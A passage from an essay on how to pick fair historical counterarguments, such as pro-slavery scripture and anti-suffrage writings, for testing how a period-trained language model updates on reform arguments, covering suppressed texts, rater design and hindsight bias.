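Stringfellow could convince readers partly because of how American Protestants read the Bible. According to the historian Mark Noll's *Battle for the Bible* (2006), they had learned to open it, read a passage and decide for themselves what it meant. That method made Leviticus 25 easy for defenders of slavery to use. Abolitionists often appealed instead to the general spirit of the Bible, which worried even people who agreed with them about slavery. Leonard Bacon, a Connecticut minister who wanted to oppose slavery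 as a sin, complained in 1846 that explaining away the slaveholders in the apostles' churches took methods that would "get rid of everything".

The Bible scholar Tayler Lewis offered a subtler reply. He argued that the law of Israel allowed buying slaves from the heathen but never selling them, and that since Christ had opened salvation to everyone, there were no longer any heathen, in the religious sense, to buy. Lewis argued from scripture, as Stringfellow did, and his answer probably looks strong to many people today. Noll reports that it made little headway in 1860. Defenders of slavery grouped it with the radical position, it required knowledge of ancient history that ordinary readers lacked, and it relied on a belief in the unity of the human race that many white Americans rejected. In a review of Noll's work, McKenzie quotes him as saying that whites assumed biblical slavery "could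 only mean black slavery".

Pro-slavery writers argued from more than scripture. Elliott's 908-page *Cotton is king, and pro-slavery arguments* (1860) collects defences of slavery by seven writers, including Stringfellow. David Christy makes an economic case based on who supplied Britain with cotton and how much of what Americans imported came from countries that used slave labour. Other contributors argue from morals, law and supposed racial differences. Elliott's introduction claims that master and slave had rights in each other. In an extract on the teaching site Formative, the slave's rights include subsistence and care in sickness and old age.

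### What the opponents of suffrage argued

Wright (1913) expanded his letter into a book, *The Unexpurgated Case Against Woman Suffrage*, which gives three reasons for refusing women the parliamentary vote. He argues that women cannot back their votes with physical force, so giving them the vote would endanger the state at home and abroad. He also claims that they judge on incomplete evidence and believe what they find agreeable, and that they put family before public duty, so that a woman would join a political movement to please a son or daughter. Wright denies that education will close the gap, because he holds that acquired characteristics do not pass to the next generation and that, if they did, sons would inherit them as well as daughters.

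His evidence is thin. To generalise about women, he tried to recall all those he had met, left out any he thought abnormal, and looked for what the rest had in common. He then asks readers to check the result against their own experience. He also spends several pages on the character of John Stuart Mill, the best-known male advocate of suffrage, whom he accuses of dishonesty.

An opponent of suffrage could see these weaknesses at the time. The Spectator, a weekly, shared Wright's conclusion, but its review, *Almroth Wright on Woman Suffrage* (1913), called his line of argument neither sound nor expedient. The reviewer said Wright had mistaken about five percent of women for the whole sex, and so had thrown away the best argument on his side, that most women were indifferent to the vote. The reviewer preferred to argue from custom. Men are stronger, but centuries of convention had taught them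 not to use that strength against women, and treating the sexes as equals would destroy this protection. The reviewer admitted that these were assertions and not proofs.

Three years later a group of American women made a broader case in *Anti-Suffrage Essays*. The men of Massachusetts had voted down women's suffrage in November 1915 by a majority of 133,447. Bernbaum (1916), writing in the same book, gives three reasons for the victory: nine women in ten did not want the vote, voters who stay at home produce bad government, and the suffragists' conduct had disgusted men. His nine in ten includes every woman who was indifferent, so it's not a count of opponents.

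Mrs. A. J. George, who wrote the first essay, denies that men and women have separate interests that the vote would protect. She argues that the men of each social group already represent its women, and that women who demanded equal rights would have to give up their legal privileges. Like Wright, she thinks women are unsuited to government, but she insists that this is not a question of superiority. Other contributors write about schools, industry and social work, often from experience. A library catalogue describes Bernbaum's collection as containing some of the most convincing anti-suffrage arguments of the period.

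The standards of fairness therefore pick different opponents:

| Standard | Against women's suffrage | Against abolition |
|---|---|---|
| What readers met | Wright's letter of 1912 | Stringfellow's newspaper essay, for a Virginia Baptist |
| Equal space and quality | The Spectator reviewer's case from custom, if readers rate it level with the leaflet | A page of Stringfellow against a page of Barnes |
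| Strongest case | *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, if the cutoff allows | The best chapters of Elliott's collection |

Elliott's collection also shows that a text's existence is poor evidence that people read it. The publisher sold it only by subscription, and probably few subscribers read all 908 pages.

### Matching the reply to the claim

Even a strong text is a poor counterargument if it answers a different kind of claim. Stringfellow's later work makes both scriptural and economic claims. According to Chesapeake Heartland's *Debating Slavery*, the 1856 edition adds census figures meant to show that the South was more prosperous than the free North, a claim that no reading of Leviticus can answer.

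| Kind of claim | Example | What a reply needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scriptural | Leviticus let the Israelites own slaves | Another reading of the same authority, such as Lewis's |
| Economic | The slaveholding South was richer than the North | Better figures, or a reason why wealth doesn't settle the question |
| Factual | Nine Massachusetts women in ten did not want the vote | A count of what women wanted |
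| Social | Men already represent the women of their group | Cases in which their interests conflicted |

Stringfellow's argument from mercy belongs partly in the factual row. He writes that slaves lived better than any equal number of labourers on earth, and that more than two hundred slaves near his home had inherited part of a master's estate. Someone could have checked the second claim in the county's wills.

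A reply can rebut a factual claim and still have little bearing on the main question. Suffragists circulated a flyer that stated, under the heading "How Women Vote", that only Arizona, California, Colorado and Washington had eight-hour laws for working women. Bernbaum answered that legislatures elected by men alone had passed the laws in California and Washington. This undercuts the suggestion that women's votes had produced the laws, but it's a weak reason to deny women the vote. A sensible reader could change their mind about the eight-hour laws and hardly at all about suffrage, which is another reason to ask the model about factual claims separately.

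### What is missing from the record

All these texts reached print and survived. Many others had worse luck, and some of that was deliberate.

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed antislavery tracts from New York to prominent southerners. A group in Charleston broke into the post office and burned bags of them, as Library of America's *From American Antislavery Writings* (2016) recounts. President Andrew Jackson asked for severe penalties for mailing publications meant to incite slaves to revolt. The Senate declined to pass such a law, but officials still suppressed the tracts. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *The Post-Office Controversy* that Postmaster General Amos Kendall told local postmasters they had no obligation to deliver abolitionist literature. In Charleston a guard escorted the mail to the post office, where officials removed the tracts, according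 to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*.

In 1849 villagers in Pendleton, South Carolina, forced their way into the post office and burned 38 abolitionist pamphlets. According to the scholarly journal Southern Spaces, they first read extracts aloud on the village green. So some people in Pendleton heard abolitionist arguments, but in passages that opponents of abolition had chosen.

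From 1836 the US House of Representatives set aside all petitions about slavery under the gag rule. According to the teaching site DocsTeach, the House did not read the petitions on the floor, refer them to a committee or print them. It adopted a stricter version of the rule in 1840 and dropped it in 1844. A model that learned from the printed proceedings of those years would be trained on fewer antislavery petitions than people sent.

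Enslaved people had the most to say about slavery, but they could seldom publish replies to writers like Stringfellow, who described them as content. He wrote that, but for northern agitation, "we would educate our slaves generally", conceding that slaveholders generally did not. Some people who had escaped or gained their freedom did publish, including Frederick Douglass, but they were a small fraction of all who had been enslaved.

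Which arguments survive also depends on what libraries kept. *Abolitionist Networks* (Soni, Klein and Eisenstein, 2021) notes that abolitionist newspapers edited by white people, and white men in particular, have survived more fully and are easier for researchers to get. The paper traces changes in word meanings across ten newspapers from 1827 to 1865 to find which ones adopted new uses first. Two newspapers edited by women led many of the changes: *The Provincial Freeman*, whose editor was a Black woman, and *The Lily*, a suffrage paper. This is a reason to suspect that the new ideas didn't start in the best-preserved newspapers, although leading a change in vocabulary isn't the same as having the best arguments. TypewriterLM's training text is nearly all books, so it probably contains little of either newspaper.

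The case for reproducing these gaps is strongest when the question is historical. If the researcher wants to know what could have persuaded a reader in Charleston in 1836, adding tracts that the postmaster had removed would give the wrong answer. Any correction also requires someone today, who knows how the debate ended, to decide who deserved to be heard more.

The fact that a mob burned a pamphlet is not evidence of whether its argument was good. A researcher who leaves the pamphlet out because it was burned treats the burning as a rebuttal. The model's training text is already missing arguments that were suppressed this way, so leaving them out of the context excludes them a second time.

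In a test of how well reasons persuade, correcting for suppression seems right to me only in a limited form. Researchers should add surviving texts by people who were demonstrably kept out of print or the mail, but never write new ones on their behalf.

The tracts burned in Charleston pass this test because copies survive elsewhere. Wright's case fails it because he had access to *The Times* and a London publisher, even though his preface complains that the influence of women had made men "leave unsaid many things". The researcher can also measure the update with and without the added texts. If it is 0.3 in log-odds without them and 0.8 with them, more than half of the effect was missing because of gaps in the record.

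### A procedure for choosing the texts

The following steps leave the researcher as little room as possible to pick a favourite:

1. Fix the question and the window of dates.
2. List every text on the question that a periodical of the time reviewed or answered by name, along with the replies.
3. Sort the list by side and by kind of claim, and draw from each group at random.
4. Cut the chosen texts to the same length by a fixed rule.
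5. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the test rate how strong each text is.
6. Publish the list, the excerpts and the ratings before running the model.

Suppose the question is whether women should have the vote in British parliamentary elections, the model is TypewriterLM, and the window runs from January 1911 to December 1913. A modern Routledge anthology includes some candidate texts with their dates. Its editors chose with hindsight, so the anthology is more useful for finding candidates than for deciding which to use, and each candidate still needs a review or reply from the period.

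| Candidate | Date | In the window? |
|---|---|---|
| Ward's appeal | June 1889 | No |
| Wright's letter to *The Times* | March 1912 | Yes |
| Leonora Lockhart, "At the Cross-Roads" | 1912 | Yes |
| Frances Low, "Why We Oppose Women Suffrage" | March 1913 | Yes |
| Wright's book | by October 1913 | Yes, barely |
| Ethel Colquhoun, "The Superfluous Woman" | March 1914 | No |
| *Anti-Suffrage Essays* | 1916 | No |

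The cutoff therefore excludes what may be the best anti-suffrage collection of the period. Bernbaum's introduction opens with the 1915 vote totals, so including the collection would add news as well as arguments, as Catt's 1917 address would. If a contributor published the same argument before 1914, that earlier version can go on the list.

Wright's letter is a better choice than his book. The Spectator reviewed the book on 18 October 1913, and a New Zealand newspaper on Papers Past was still calling it recent on 24 December. Most replies to it probably came out in 1914 or later, so the window would include the book but exclude many of the answers. In contrast, The Spectator (1912) reported on 6 April that critics, several of them medical men, had already answered the letter in *The Times*. The novelist May Sinclair also wrote rebuttals, which Gillespie discusses in a chapter on the dispute,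 and these would pair naturally with Wright's letter.

Each excerpt could be the first 600 words of the main argument, ending at a paragraph break. Two such excerpts take about 1,600 tokens, well within TypewriterLM's limit of 8,192.

The readers should see the excerpts without names or dates and answer a question such as "How good a reason does this give to someone who doesn't already agree?" If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a different group rates each text, the standard error of the difference between two texts' mean ratings is about 0.61 with 12 readers per text and 0.30 with 50. A half-point gap could therefore be noise even with 50 readers per text.

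These ratings let the researcher apply the equal-quality standard. To reflect what readers encountered, they can replace the equal random draw with one weighted by circulation, where figures exist. To apply the strongest-case standard, they can take the highest-rated text from each group. All three standards use the same list, so testing them all takes little extra work and shows whether the update depends on the choice of standard. If the researcher can test only one, equal quality looks like the best default for a test of reasons, as long as they report any good texts that had no match.

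### Choosing opponents when the winner is known

Anyone who chooses counterarguments today knows that women got the vote and that slavery ended, so it is easy to pick weak ones without meaning to. Virginia Tech's teaching module *Should Women Vote?* represents Wright with his passage on women's "intellectual defects". That is a reasonable choice for a history class, since students should know that people said such things, but in a test of reform arguments it would give the suffragists an easy win.

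Removing insulting material from opponents' arguments is also a mistake. Without it, Wright would lose much of his argument and become an opponent who never existed. It's better to keep his text intact and add another opponent, such as the Spectator's reviewer, who disagreed with him about why women should not vote.

Hindsight also affects the choice of reform texts. Noll says that the preacher Henry Ward Beecher's appeal to the spirit of the Bible doubtless carries more weight today than it did in 1860, when many religious Americans found it disturbing. Modern raters would probably score Beecher and Lewis higher than readers of the time did. Hiding the purpose of the test doesn't remove this bias, because the raters still know which side won.

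Judgements made before the outcome was known are a useful check on modern ratings. The Spectator's reviewer had every reason to want Wright's book to be good, but judged it harshly in October 1913, not knowing that British women would begin voting within a few years. A hostile verdict from an ally is fairly strong evidence that a text was weak even by its own side's standards. An argument that opponents answered at length was probably one they feared. Where period judgements and modern ratings disagree, the researcher should publish both.

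### Why the outcome can't set the target

The model's final position is a poor test of whether the texts were selected fairly. If the model reads both sides and still opposes suffrage, the researcher may suspect that the reform texts were too weak and look for better ones. Doing so assumes that the better arguments won the historical dispute and would have won it without help.

Evidence from Britain suggests that arguments against slavery gained support partly because of industrialisation. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, studied about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. Places that industrialised more sent more petitions. To test whether industry was a cause, Figueroa and Fouka used the locations of coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which helped determine where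 industry grew but long predated the campaign.

Members of Parliament show a similar pattern. In 1833, those with manufacturing interests were more likely to take the antislavery side in votes on abolition. Only one of these manufacturers had links to colonial plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests. But economic interest doesn't fully explain the votes, since just 7 percent of titled members had links to slave ownership, and they were if anything less favourable to abolition than others. The manufacturers also spoke more about fairness and avoiding harm, even in debates on other subjects. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values and economic interest drove the change.

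Noll recounts that Harriet Beecher Stowe made a similar point in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, where a slaveholder suggests that if the price of cotton fell for good, the churches would soon discover that the Bible opposed slavery. Only the Civil War settled the question in the United States.

The suffrage dispute gives a simpler reason to be cautious about judging arguments by their outcomes. The men of Massachusetts rejected votes for women by a huge margin in 1915, and less than five years later the US Constitution guaranteed them. If outcomes measured the strength of arguments, the case against suffrage would have gone from much the stronger to the weaker in that time. The arguments can't have changed that much so quickly, but the country had been through a world war.

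A period model has no plantation or political seat to lose, so in one respect an argument might sway it more easily than it swayed people. But the model also lacks some of the experiences that changed people's minds, such as working beside women in a wartime factory or seeing women vote in a neighbouring state. The historical result therefore can't be used to determine how much the model's answer should change. If the model still rejects the reform after the researcher has followed the published procedure, the researcher should report that result and leave the list unchanged.
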